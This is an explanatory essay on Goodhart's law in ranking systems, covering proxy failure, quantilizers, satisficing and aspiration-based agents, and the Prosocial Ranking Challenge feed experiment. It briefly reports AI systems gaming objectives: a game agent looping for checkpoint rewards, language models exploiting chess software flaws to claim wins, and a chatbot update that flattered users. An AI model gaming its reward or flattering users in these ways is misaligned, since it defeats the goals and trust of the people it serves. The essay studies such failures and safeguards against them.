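A panel that asks for 60% worthwhile sessions is relying on survey answers whose meaning may change once engineers tune the service to produce more "yes" responses. The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975, arguing that statistical patterns tend to collapse when somebody uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its usual wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

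A team can look for a better measure, and it can also push less hard on the one it has.

### How a good proxy fails at the top

Suppose a service has 10,000 videos. For 9,990 of them, longer watch time always means more value to viewers, with values spread evenly from 0 to 10. The other ten are streams that people fall asleep in front of, which have the longest watch times and a value of 0. The rankings by watch time and by value still have a correlation of 0.994.

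Now let the service pick videos at random from the top of the watch-time ranking, and vary how much of the ranking counts as the top:

| The service picks from | Share that are sleep streams | Average value to viewers |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 videos | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| Top 50% by watch time | 0.2% | 7.5 |
| Top 10% | 1% | 9.4 |
| Top 5% | 2% | 9.6 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 9.0 |
| Top 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

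Choosing more strictly helps viewers until about the top 5%. Beyond that, the system over-optimises and makes them worse off. The team could easily miss this in testing, because a random sample of 100 videos has a 90% chance of including no sleep streams.

Proxies fail in other ways too. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists four variants of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished. On a video service they might look like this:

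- Regressional: the top scores are partly luck, so the winners turn out worse than their scores.
- Extremal: watch time tracks value in ordinary sessions but not in eight-hour ones.
- Causal: satisfied viewers write long comments, so the service nags everyone to comment, and nobody is any more satisfied.
- Adversarial: producers learn that watch time counts, and pad ten-minute videos to twenty.

Limiting the pressure helps most with the extremal kind. Nagging people to comment is useless however gently the service does it.

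AI systems have found such gaps in practice. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that learned to circle endlessly, collecting checkpoint rewards, instead of finishing the race. It also cites language models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, that researchers told to beat a chess program. The models often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win once they inferred they couldn't win legally.

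In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how the damage grows with more optimisation. They used one large model to stand in for people's true preferences, trained other models to imitate its scores, and then optimised language models against the imitations. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, and they fitted curves to the widening gap between its scores and the imitations' scores. The experiments used real language models but only a simulation of what people want. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* notes that Pang and colleagues found the same divergence in conditional text generation.

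### When more pressure still helps

Whether pressure eventually does harm depends largely on the proxy's biggest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as

$$M = G + \xi,$$

where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is the error. They ask what happens to the goal among the top-scoring options as the cut-off for "top" rises. If the errors are independent of the goal, the answer varies with their distribution.

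With errors that follow a bell curve, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers fades, but very slowly. With exponential errors and a goal that can't exceed 1, selecting harder helps for a while and then has no further effect. For example, if $G$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the average error is 0.25, the average $G$ among the top scorers rises to 0.77 and stays there. When errors follow a power law, very large ones, such as the eight hours a sleeping viewer adds to the log, are rare but not negligible. The correlation can then turn negative, so that selecting harder makes the result worse.

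El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from the last case. If the overall correlation is $\rho$, a team should not select a smaller fraction of the options than

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho^2} - 1}.$$

A team can safely select roughly the top half with a correlation of 0.9, the top 14% with 0.99, and the top 1% only with 0.99995.

The rule is too strict to use as a general design standard. One platform's predictions of survey answers had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers. The formula gives 490% for that correlation, so under the rule the platform shouldn't select at all. Yet platforms have improved their feeds with predictions like these. Predicted survey answers lie within a fixed range, so they can't have power-law errors. The warning applies better to raw watch time, which can have such errors.

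Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. They define four possible outcomes of ever-increasing pressure:

| Outcome | Correlation of proxy and goal among top scorers | Average goal among top scorers |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
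| Benign | Falls to zero | Still rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

If the goal and the errors both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the errors, the outcome is benign. Let $a$ be the variance of the goal, $b$ the variance of the errors and $c$ their covariance, which is positive when they tend to rise together. For a high cut-off $m$,

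$$E[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m.$$

With $a = 1$, $b = 0.25$ and $c = 0$, each extra point on the proxy still brings 0.8 of a point on the goal. The proxy no longer helps rank the very best options against each other, but choosing one of them is still a good idea.

The strong example has power-law errors that tend to be large when the goal is low. Dull videos might produce such errors if viewers are most likely to fall asleep during them and leave the player running. In one version of the example, the average goal is about $1/m^2$ for a high cut-off $m$, so doubling the cut-off cuts the goal to a quarter. Thinner-tailed errors make the goal fall *faster* in this example. A team therefore needs to check both how large its errors are and whether the largest ones fall on its worst items.

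These results are proofs about idealised distributions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ran a very simplified simulation of a recommender whose suggestions change the user's preferences, and found that a strong Goodhart effect can appear. They conclude that testing an algorithm on a fixed dataset isn't enough, because the dataset doesn't change in response to what the algorithm shows.

### Leaving an objective out

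A proxy can also fail because it omits something people care about, even if it perfectly measures everything it covers. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system that uses limited resources to serve several objectives but gets credit for only some of them.

The illustration is a content recommender with four objectives: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. True value is the sum of the four. To represent limits on the user's attention and screen space, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure.

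Suppose the service starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 and the other two at 7, and no objective can fall below zero. (The starting values and the floor are invented.)

| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and wellbeing, each | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
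| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For the first half of the optimisation, the proxy and the true value rise together, but by the end users are worse off than at the start. The same happens in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own plots, whichever two of the four objectives the proxy includes.

If the optimisation settles, every omitted objective provably ends at its lowest possible level. If diversity were omitted and still above its minimum, the system could score higher by giving up a little diversity and using the freed space to raise revenue, so the optimisation would not yet have settled.

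Whether the result is a disaster depends on further assumptions:

- People want more of every objective, and every objective uses some of the shared resources.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can bring this about.
- At least one omitted objective can fall very low.
- The system optimises a fixed proxy all the way to the end.

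Under these conditions, the loss can be arbitrarily large, whichever optimisation algorithm is used. In its meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), NeurIPS recorded a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. The assumption about shared resources fits some conflicts on a video service better than others. Late-night viewing and sleep compete for the same hours, but faster loading can improve viewing without reducing sleep. Real services also change their formulas long before any optimisation is complete.

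#### Two remedies, and their combination

The system could *leave the omitted objectives as they are*, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the example, though, holding diversity and wellbeing at 7 leaves no room for revenue and engagement quality to grow, so the true value stays at 16. This approach also requires identifying what the system must not disturb, which is hard if nobody has listed it.

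Designers could instead *keep revising the proxy*. At regular intervals, they reward the objectives that currently bring the most value per unit of resource. In the example, an objective at level $s$ brings $1/(2s)$ per unit. At the start this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and 0.07 for the others, so the original proxy is the right one for now. When all four objectives reach 5, the designers switch the optimiser off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works if the system changes things slowly compared with the reviews and doesn't waste resources. A wasteful system might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and then the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

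Combining the remedies does better. In each round, the system trades the most valuable objective against the least valuable one and leaves the rest alone. It first trades wellbeing for revenue, bringing both to 5 and the total to 18. Then it trades diversity for engagement quality, bringing the total to 20, the highest possible. The proof covers the general case, provided that value has diminishing returns and resource requirements rise.

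At each review, someone has to know how much wellbeing matters, and the designers left wellbeing out because they couldn't easily measure it. Still, an occasional measurement may be enough for a team to see that the proxy needs revising.

### How much pressure is safe?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) is about objectives that score outcomes, such as user retention, regardless of the actions that produced them. Rewarding a recommender for imitating human editors is a different kind of objective because it scores the recommender's choices.

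By one calculation, a proxy must contain at least $D/p$ bits of information about people's preferences before a very capable system can safely maximise it. $p$ is the system's best chance, averaged over possible environments, of bringing about any particular outcome, and $D$ measures how far acceptable performance lies above the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. If $p$ is one in a million, acceptable performance is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal delivers about 0.01, then $D$ is 2.3 and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits.

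That is about 300 kilobytes, which a developer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure because they suppose that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that a safe plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. Their main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but argue that the requirement would still be very large. The catastrophe they have in mind is unlikely for a ranking formula that picks among a few hundred videos.

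Their other result bears more directly on design. Let $P_0$ be a harmless starting policy and let the system choose a policy $P$ that maximises

$$\lambda \, E_P[\text{proxy score}] - \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0).$$

The second term (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) grows as $P$ moves away from $P_0$, so $\lambda$ sets the optimisation pressure. Marklund and colleagues prove that even with very little information about people's preferences, some combination of a proxy and a positive $\lambda$ will beat the starting policy, as long as some harmless policies are better than others. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". Developers of language models already use such a penalty and also stop training early, but the theorem does not give them a value for $\lambda$.

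Maier and colleagues think that nobody can know in advance when a proxy will break, because that depends on how it differs from the true goal, which has no exact mathematical form. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation, such as stopping early with a safety margin. Their paper builds on other people's proofs and has no new experiment. But if the breaking point is unknown, nobody can be sure that a given limit falls short of it. A recommender team is better placed than this suggests, since it can optimise harder in gradual steps, survey viewers along the way and see when their answers get worse.

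### A satisficer, and Armstrong's objection

The simplest way to reduce optimisation pressure is to accept any option whose proxy score reaches a threshold. In the catalogue of 10,000 videos, a threshold that admits the top 10% accepts 1,000 videos, including all ten sleep streams. If the service picks among them at random, viewers get a sleep stream 1% of the time. But the rule also allows the software to go through the list from the top, in which case viewers get a sleep stream every time.

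The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that a satisficer has no reason not to become a maximiser. If an agent's goal is an expected watch time of at least 45 minutes and it can choose how to reach that goal, it could build or switch on a program that maximises watch time. That program would deliver perhaps 90 minutes, which meets the threshold. Maximising may even be the easiest route, because maximisers are well understood and a carefully restrained successor would take more work to build.

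A ranking program can't decide to replace itself, so the objection is weak against the software alone, but it is stronger against the organisation. Managers who ask for 2% more watch time will also accept 6%, and the easiest way for an engineer to be sure of 2% is to run the existing optimiser at full strength. To prevent that, the managers would need to set an upper limit as well, or specify how to choose among acceptable options.

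### Quantilizers

A quantilizer specifies that choice. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as a safer alternative to maximisers. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the danger with a maximiser that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

The quantilizer needs a base distribution, which gives the probability that some trusted process would choose each option. It then works in three steps:

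1. Rank the options by the proxy.
2. Keep the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution, measured by probability.
3. Pick from what is left at random, in proportion to the base probabilities.

With $q$ at 10%, step 2 throws away nine-tenths of the probability, so each surviving option becomes ten times as likely. If $\gamma(x)$ is the base probability of option $x$, its new probability is at most

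$$\frac{\gamma(x)}{q}.$$

A harmful strategy that the trusted process would choose 0.1% of the time therefore has at most a 1% chance of being chosen, however high its proxy score. A maximiser might always choose it. Average harm is likewise at most ten times what the trusted process causes. These bounds are proven, and they hold even if nobody knows which options are harmful.

A similar bound applies to a chat model that writes 20 replies and keeps the one with the highest score. A reply must be among the 20 to be kept, so one that the model writes 0.1% of the time is kept at most 2% of the time.

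#### Where the bound is weak

The guarantee weakens as harmful choices become more common in the base distribution. If the team uses its current recommender's choices as the base, and 5% of those are harmful, a quantilizer that samples from the top 10% could choose a harmful video up to 50% of the time. If human editors supply the base distribution, harmful videos may be rarer, but the quantilizer can never choose something that no editor would.

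Repeated choices also weaken the bound. Suppose a run of five dieting videos occurs in one session in a million under the base distribution. If a 10% quantilizer picks each video separately, it can make each pick ten times as likely, so the whole run could become 100,000 times as likely and occur in one session in ten. If it picks whole sessions instead, the run can become at most ten times as likely, which limits it to one session in 100,000. That requires a base distribution over whole sessions, which takes much more data to estimate.

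The team also has to choose $q$. In the catalogue example the best value is around 5%, but the team can work that out only if it knows how common the sleep streams are. If there were ten times as many, the best $q$ would be less strict.

### Aiming for a region

Many measures, including watch time, have a sensible range. A viewer might want about 45 minutes of television in an evening, not 10 or 90. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, designed an agent that aims for a region of acceptable results without trying to maximise anything within it. The region can cover several measures at once without combining them into one score. For example, a designer could ask for at least a 60% chance of a worthwhile evening and at most a 20% chance of an unplanned late night.

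Before it starts, the agent finds a few reference policies whose average results surround some point in the region. With two measures it needs three policies, which form the corners of a triangle. It then does the following at each step:

1. Choose one candidate action freely, by any criterion or at random.
2. Choose further candidates that pull the expected result towards each corner.
3. For each candidate, move the target region, and shrink it if necessary, until the agent can still reach it after that action.
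4. Find probabilities for the candidates that keep the overall average inside the original region, giving the free choice as much probability as possible.
5. Draw an action, see what happens, and carry on with that action's target.

In an invented example with one measure, a service aims for an expected 40 to 50 minutes of viewing. It first shows either a 10-minute clip or a 50-minute episode, then either stops or adds a 30-minute show. The expected total can be anything from 10 to 40 minutes after the clip, or from 50 to 80 after the episode.

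Suppose the free choice is the clip. The agent lowers the clip's target to 30–40 minutes to make it reachable and raises the episode's target to 50–60. Giving each a 50% chance brings the average target back to 40–50. If the draw produces the clip, 20 to 30 minutes of the target remain, and adding the show meets it. If the draw produces the episode, 0 to 10 minutes remain, and the agent can stop. Half the evenings last 40 minutes and half last 50.

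Dima and colleagues prove that the expected result will fall inside the region whenever the reference policies can reach it. The proof covers environments with a finite number of states, no way to return to an earlier state, and probabilities the agent already knows. They also ran experiments, none of which involved people. Numerical experiments on random decision trees suggest that finding the reference policies stays manageable as the number of measures grows, and preliminary experiments suggest that an agent could learn the policies for a single measure by trial and error.

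The design answers part of Armstrong's objection, because a region can have an upper limit. A program that maximised watch time would exceed the 50-minute limit and fail. Even if a designer sets only a minimum, the targets can narrow as the agent acts, so the agent avoids maximising in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would. SITAlign, by comparison, sets thresholds on some objectives but still maximises another.

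But the guarantee covers averages, which can hide large differences between evenings. Dima and colleagues suggest using the free choice to keep the total predictable or to stay close to a default policy learned from people. The calculation also depends on the agent's model of the viewer, and it is wrong from the first step if the "10-minute" clip usually leads to an hour of similar clips. And a sleep stream that happened to log 45 minutes would count as a success.

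### What holding back costs

All three designs give up performance when the proxy is sound. Without the sleep streams, a maximiser in the catalogue example would deliver a value of 10, while a 10% quantilizer would average 9.5. Giving up that half-point would be worthwhile if there were even a one-in-ten chance that the catalogue contained the ten sleep streams, since the maximiser would then average 9 and the quantilizer would still average about 9.5.

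Real systems don't have such precise numbers, and Google DeepMind called for more evidence on the trade-off in its 2025 paper on AI safety. None of the results on quantilizers or aspiration-based agents comes from a deployed recommender. When Facebook removed some quality scores, views rose at first and activity later fell, which shows that a proxy and an objective can diverge in a live service. It doesn't show what would have happened if Facebook had optimised the same formula less hard. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the chatbot flatter its users, is another case from a deployed system.

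A video service could collect the missing evidence itself by randomly assigning users to picks from the top 10%, 5% or 1% of the watch-time ranking and asking each group to rate what they saw. In the catalogue example, the average rating falls from 9.6 for the top 5% to 9.0 for the top 1%. Detecting that drop would take about 230 accurate ratings per group, according to the sample-size formula for two groups. The team would have to keep the ratings out of the ranking formula, or the system would start optimising for them too.

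## Comparing many candidate strategies

An experiment that tests the top 10%, 5% and 1% of a watch-time ranking compares three settings of one design. Designs that differ more widely, such as a feed with extra news and a feed with fewer insults, are also worth comparing, because nobody can reliably predict which objectives each design will improve.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative ranking algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X. Four were designed to reduce hostility between supporters of rival parties, but only one of these had a statistically significant effect on it. The fifth added news stories to people's feeds to increase their knowledge of current events. It had no detectable effect on their knowledge, but it reduced hostility about as much as the best of the other four.

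Testing varied candidates also shows which trade-offs are available. Suppose the video service with policies A to D had tested only A (60 minutes and 40% worthwhile sessions) and D (45 minutes and 45%). It would have concluded that each extra percentage point of worthwhile sessions meant losing three minutes of viewing. It would have missed policy B (50 minutes and 53%), which gains 13 points over A and loses only about 0.8 minutes per point.

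### How to run the comparison

1. Collect proposals from people who disagree about what is wrong with the current system.
2. Set thresholds, and drop any proposal that already fails one, for example because it is too slow.
3. Test the remaining candidates at the same time against one control group, measuring every objective for every candidate.
4. Choose a candidate that meets the thresholds, and test it again on people who weren't in the first experiment.

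Social scientists call a large version of the third step a megastudy. Stray and colleagues took inspiration from one by Voelkel and colleagues (2024), who tested 25 treatments for partisan animosity and antidemocratic attitudes. A megastudy keeps the participants, survey questions and month the same for every treatment. If 25 teams had each run a separate experiment, differences in these could have affected their results.

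Sharing a control group also reduces the number of people needed. The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its chance error. For a candidate with $n$ users and a control group of $n_0$, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n_0}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. With five groups of 1,400 and a control group of 2,800, the experiment needs 9,800 people. Five separate experiments with the same precision would need about 18,700, because each would have to recruit its own control group.

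For a fixed total sample size, the treatment effect estimates are most precise when the control group is $\sqrt{k}$ times as large as each of the $k$ treatment groups, or about 2.2 times as large for five candidates. Stray and colleagues made their control group about twice as large as each treatment group.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge began as an open competition with 21 entries, from which judges picked eight finalists. Some finalists proposed adding credible news, and others proposed ranking moral outrage lower. One proposed a warning to discourage people from scrolling further when nothing good was left to show. The finalists had about a month to build working software, and the organisers could afford to test only five algorithms.

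Three of those five came from the competition. Stray and colleagues chose the other two, partly because they only reorder posts, which makes them simple to run. Both use classifiers from Google Jigsaw, which helped pay for testing them.

| Algorithm | What it does to the feed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that score well for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity |
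| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ("Downrank Toxic" for short) | Does the same, but also moves down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that defy political stereotypes, such as a conservative praising a Democrat |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces posts about politics and social issues with ones that a language model expects both Republicans and Democrats to value |
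| Add News | Adds stories from 95 credible news outlets, matched to the user's interests, up to 15% of posts |

The candidates themselves use weights and thresholds. Downrank Toxic scores each post with a weighted sum,

$$\text{score} = B - \tfrac{1}{2}P - \tfrac{1}{2}T,$$

where $B$ is the average of the six positive scores, $P$ covers divisive persuasion such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and $T$ covers toxicity such as insults and threats. Suppose an eloquent attack on a politician has $B = 0.6$, $P = 0.5$ and $T = 0.3$, and a dull but polite comment has 0.4, 0.1 and 0. Uprank Bridging considers only $B$ and puts the attack first. Downrank Toxic gives the attack 0.20 and the comment 0.35, so the comment comes first.

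Under Diverse Approval, the language model rates a post from 1 to 5 for an average Republican and an average Democrat, and the post passes only if both ratings are at least 3. A post with two 3s passes, while one with ratings of 5 and 2 fails despite its higher average.

Every algorithm also had to return a new ranking within half a second, and all of them did so more than 95% of the time. During preparation, the researchers dropped a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly detected long comments.

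#### The experiment

More than 250,000 people started a screening survey, and about 17,100 installed a browser extension. The final sample was the 9,386 who kept it installed for at least a week and completed the first survey. Stray and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of the five algorithms or to the control group, which saw the platforms' normal rankings.

When someone opened a feed, the extension fetched the first few dozen posts and sent them to the researchers' server. The server reordered, replaced or added posts and sent them back. Control-group posts also went through the server and came back unchanged after the same delay, so a slower feed couldn't explain any difference between the groups.

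The experiment ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, with the American presidential election in the middle. Participants answered surveys when they joined, in the week before the election and in the week before the January inauguration. The researchers had registered their outcomes in advance, along with a plan to pool all five algorithms for the main analysis. In standard deviations, the pooled results were:

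| Outcome | Average effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Polarisation | −0.027 | 0.012 |
| Reported experience on the platforms | −0.038 | 0.012 |
| Wellbeing | −0.003 | 0.019 |
| Trust in other people | +0.062 | 0.029 |

The polarisation index combines how warmly people feel towards each party's supporters and how comfortable they are having them as friends. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings about their own side and the other side shrank by about 1.5 points, from an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues compare this with a long-term rise of about 0.6 points a year in the United States, which makes it equal to about two and a half years of that rise. (The 1.5 points alone narrowly miss significance at the 5% level, although the full index reaches it.)

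Scores got slightly worse on the index of reported experience, which covers whether people had recently felt a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them badly or that they considered bad for the world. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that this may be because there was no proper round of user testing, or because more news about the other side is a bit depressing. A small user test before the main experiment might have caught some of the problem.

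The researchers detected no effect on wellbeing. The 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to +0.03, which rules out an average gain as large as the 0.06 that people got from leaving Facebook for six weeks, but not a gain or loss of 0.02. The two studies used different questions, however.

#### Time on the platforms

Stray and colleagues report that active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants averaged only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3.0 on X through the extension, so these are changes of roughly 7% to 11%. The team doesn't know why X differs.

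The pooled figures may contain an error, because they almost exactly match the results for the two algorithms with Jigsaw's classifiers alone. A simple average of all five algorithms gives −0.29 minutes for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and +0.13 for X. These changes are in the same directions as the pooled figures, but the gain on X is less than half as large.

Stray and colleagues conclude that not every platform is on the Pareto frontier between business and social benefit. The result for X supports this, since an algorithm that reduces polarisation and increases use would dominate the existing one on those two measures. But the experiment changed each participant's three feeds at once, so nobody can tell how much of the fall in polarisation came from X. Minutes in a desktop browser are also only a proxy for what the company earns.

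#### Results for each algorithm

The individual results show how much the five differ. The first three columns of results are in standard deviations and the last three in minutes a day. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

| Algorithm | Polarisation | Experience | Wellbeing | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |
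| Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |

The standard errors for polarisation and experience are all between 0.017 and 0.019.

Stray and colleagues published results for eight survey outcomes (including the trust question) under each of five algorithms, which makes 40 tests. Five were significant, and chance alone would produce about two. Some of the effects are therefore probably real, but readers can't tell which ones from the table alone.

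#### How far to trust it

The extension worked only in Chrome on a desktop or laptop, but people mostly browse social media on phones. Stray and colleagues expect that polarisation would fall further if a platform changed everyone's feed on every device, because less polarised users share less polarising material and producers adapt to what the ranking rewards. That is plausible, but by the same reasoning the loss of experience could grow too.

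Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, although the researchers had planned for up to 12,000. Reassuringly, people dropped out at about the same rate under every algorithm, but the results may not apply to those who quit, who may have cared less about politics or disliked having their feeds changed.

Pooling gave the main analysis enough people to detect a small effect, and the pooled result shows whether informed researchers can reduce polarisation by changing a ranking. But no company would launch the average of five algorithms. The sample was also 62% Democrats or people who leaned that way, and the study ran during an election campaign, which is an unusual time to measure hostility between parties.

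### Choosing an algorithm

A team that only wants the lowest polarisation would pick Add News. If the team instead requires that reported experience fall by no more than 0.03 standard deviations (an invented threshold), Add News and Challenging Stereotypes fail. Of the three strategies that pass, Downrank Toxic reduces polarisation most. It reduces polarisation by 0.002 less than Add News but leaves reported experience 0.052 higher.

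A weighted sum would also put Downrank Toxic ahead of Add News unless the team gave polarisation more than 26 times the weight of experience (0.052 / 0.002). On these two measures, Downrank Toxic also dominates Uprank Bridging and Challenging Stereotypes. The frontier consists of Add News, Downrank Toxic, Diverse Approval and the platforms' own rankings, whose effect on both measures is zero by definition.

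All of this treats the estimates as exact, but the two polarisation estimates differ by only about 0.002, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.02. A new experiment of the same kind would need about 12,000 people under each algorithm to reliably detect a true difference of 0.02, and more than a million to detect one of 0.002.

Add News very probably fails the threshold for experience, which allows a loss of at most 0.03, because its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.103 to a loss of 0.033. The interval for Downrank Toxic runs from a loss of 0.053 to a gain of 0.021. That loss isn't statistically significant, but the true loss could easily be greater than 0.03. To show that a loss is smaller than a stated margin, the team would need a non-inferiority test, which Downrank Toxic would not pass.

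The team therefore has good grounds for rejecting Add News under this threshold, and weaker grounds for accepting Downrank Toxic.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

As in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the candidate with the best test result has probably been partly lucky, so its result is usually too high. If all the candidates are equally good and their chance errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best result overstates the truth by an average of:

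| Candidates tested | Overstatement, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Suppose 50% of sessions are worthwhile under each of 20 ranking formulas, and each estimate of that share has a standard error of one percentage point. The highest estimate will be about 51.9%. With 100 formulas it will be about 52.5%, even though the extra 80 are no better than the first 20.

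The same calculation gives a rough check on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Its polarisation estimates have standard errors of about 0.018. Because they all use the same control group, part of that error moves them up or down together, and only about 0.015 makes them differ from each other. If every algorithm really cut polarisation by the pooled 0.027, we would expect the best-looking one to show

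$$0.027 + 1.16 \times 0.015 \approx 0.044.$$

The estimate for Add News was 0.044. The five estimates vary about as much as chance alone would produce, with a standard deviation of 0.016. The algorithms may still differ, but until someone tests them again, the pooled figure is a better guess for Add News than its own result.

The five estimates for reported experience have a standard deviation of 0.027, nearly twice what chance would normally produce. If the algorithms were equally good, a spread that wide would occur only about one time in a hundred. The experiment therefore gives a team better grounds for choosing among these algorithms by their effect on users' experience than by how much they reduce polarisation.

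#### Margins and retests

Thresholds don't remove the problem, because a poor candidate can pass by luck. Suppose the threshold is 50% worthwhile sessions, the standard error is again one point, and all 20 candidates truly give 49%. Each has a 16% chance of scoring at least 50%, so the chance that at least one passes is 97%. A team that tests them one at a time and stops at the first pass will still accept a candidate whose true rate is below the threshold, after about six tests on average.

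The team can require a margin above the threshold or retest the candidates that pass. The table compares these options and shows how often each would accept a good candidate that truly gives 51%.

| Rule | Chance that at least one of 20 candidates at 49% passes | Chance that a candidate at 51% passes |
|---|---|---|
| One test, with a score of at least 50% | 97% | 84% |
| One test, with a score of at least 52% | 3% | 16% |
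| Two equal tests, with at least 50% in both | 40% | 71% |
| Two tests, the second with four times as many users per group | 7% | 82% |

Requiring a margin takes little testing and keeps out nearly all the bad candidates, but here it also rejects most of the good ones. A large retest rejects almost as many bad candidates and keeps most of the good ones. When all 20 candidates are at 49%, only about three pass the first test, so the second test needs fewer users in total than the first, even with groups four times as large.

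Retesting also gives an estimate with no built-in bias in the winner's favour, because the team didn't use the new data to pick the winner. This works only if the team reports the second result whatever it is. If the first test gives 52% and the second 50.3%, the team should plan on about 50.3%, because averaging the two would bring back some of the first test's bias. Retesting until the strategy passes would also bring back bias, because the team would again be selecting a result for being high.

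Nobody has yet repeated the challenge with the same algorithms. Stray and colleagues point to two similar studies. In one, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to push down hostile political posts on X and reduced the gap in warmth by 2.1 points. In the other, people subscribed to news outlets from the opposing political side, and the gap fell by 0.96 points. These results make it more believable that changing a feed can reduce polarisation slightly, but they don't confirm that Add News or Downrank Toxic is the best way. The Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility* gives the approach behind Uprank Bridging a confidence rating of "Emergent".

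Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building open-source recommendation software that would let Bluesky users choose feeds of this kind. This may allow a new test of such feeds, but people who choose a feed may differ from those who don't, so the developers would need to assign some users at random to learn much about its effects.

### Satisficing bandits

A side-by-side test keeps sending users to poor candidates until it ends. Software can instead shift users towards better candidates as results come in. Computer scientists call deciding how to do this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds has to divide their plays between trying new machines and playing the best one so far.

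The usual measure of failure is regret, the total reward lost by not choosing the best option every time. If $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best option and $\mu_t$ that of the option chosen at step $t$, then after $T$ steps

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_t).$$

An optimising bandit algorithm can never establish with certainty which option is best, so it must occasionally retry the others. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) explains that the algorithm's expected regret must therefore keep growing, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, $T$. A satisficing algorithm only has to find an option that clears a threshold. If the designer tolerates some chance of error, its expected regret, measured against that goal, can stay below a fixed limit however long it runs. The limit depends on how far the good options lie above the threshold, and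 halving that gap roughly quadruples the limit.

*Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) proves a similar result for regret that counts only shortfalls below the threshold. This regret stays bounded when at least one option truly meets the threshold, but a designer who sets the threshold in advance doesn't know whether any option does.

#### Two ways to stop exploring

SAT-UCB is a satisficing version of the standard UCB ("upper confidence bound") method. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) describes its rule. If any option's average so far meets the threshold, the software chooses among the options that do. Otherwise it explores as UCB does, ranking each option by its average plus a bonus that is larger for options tried less often.

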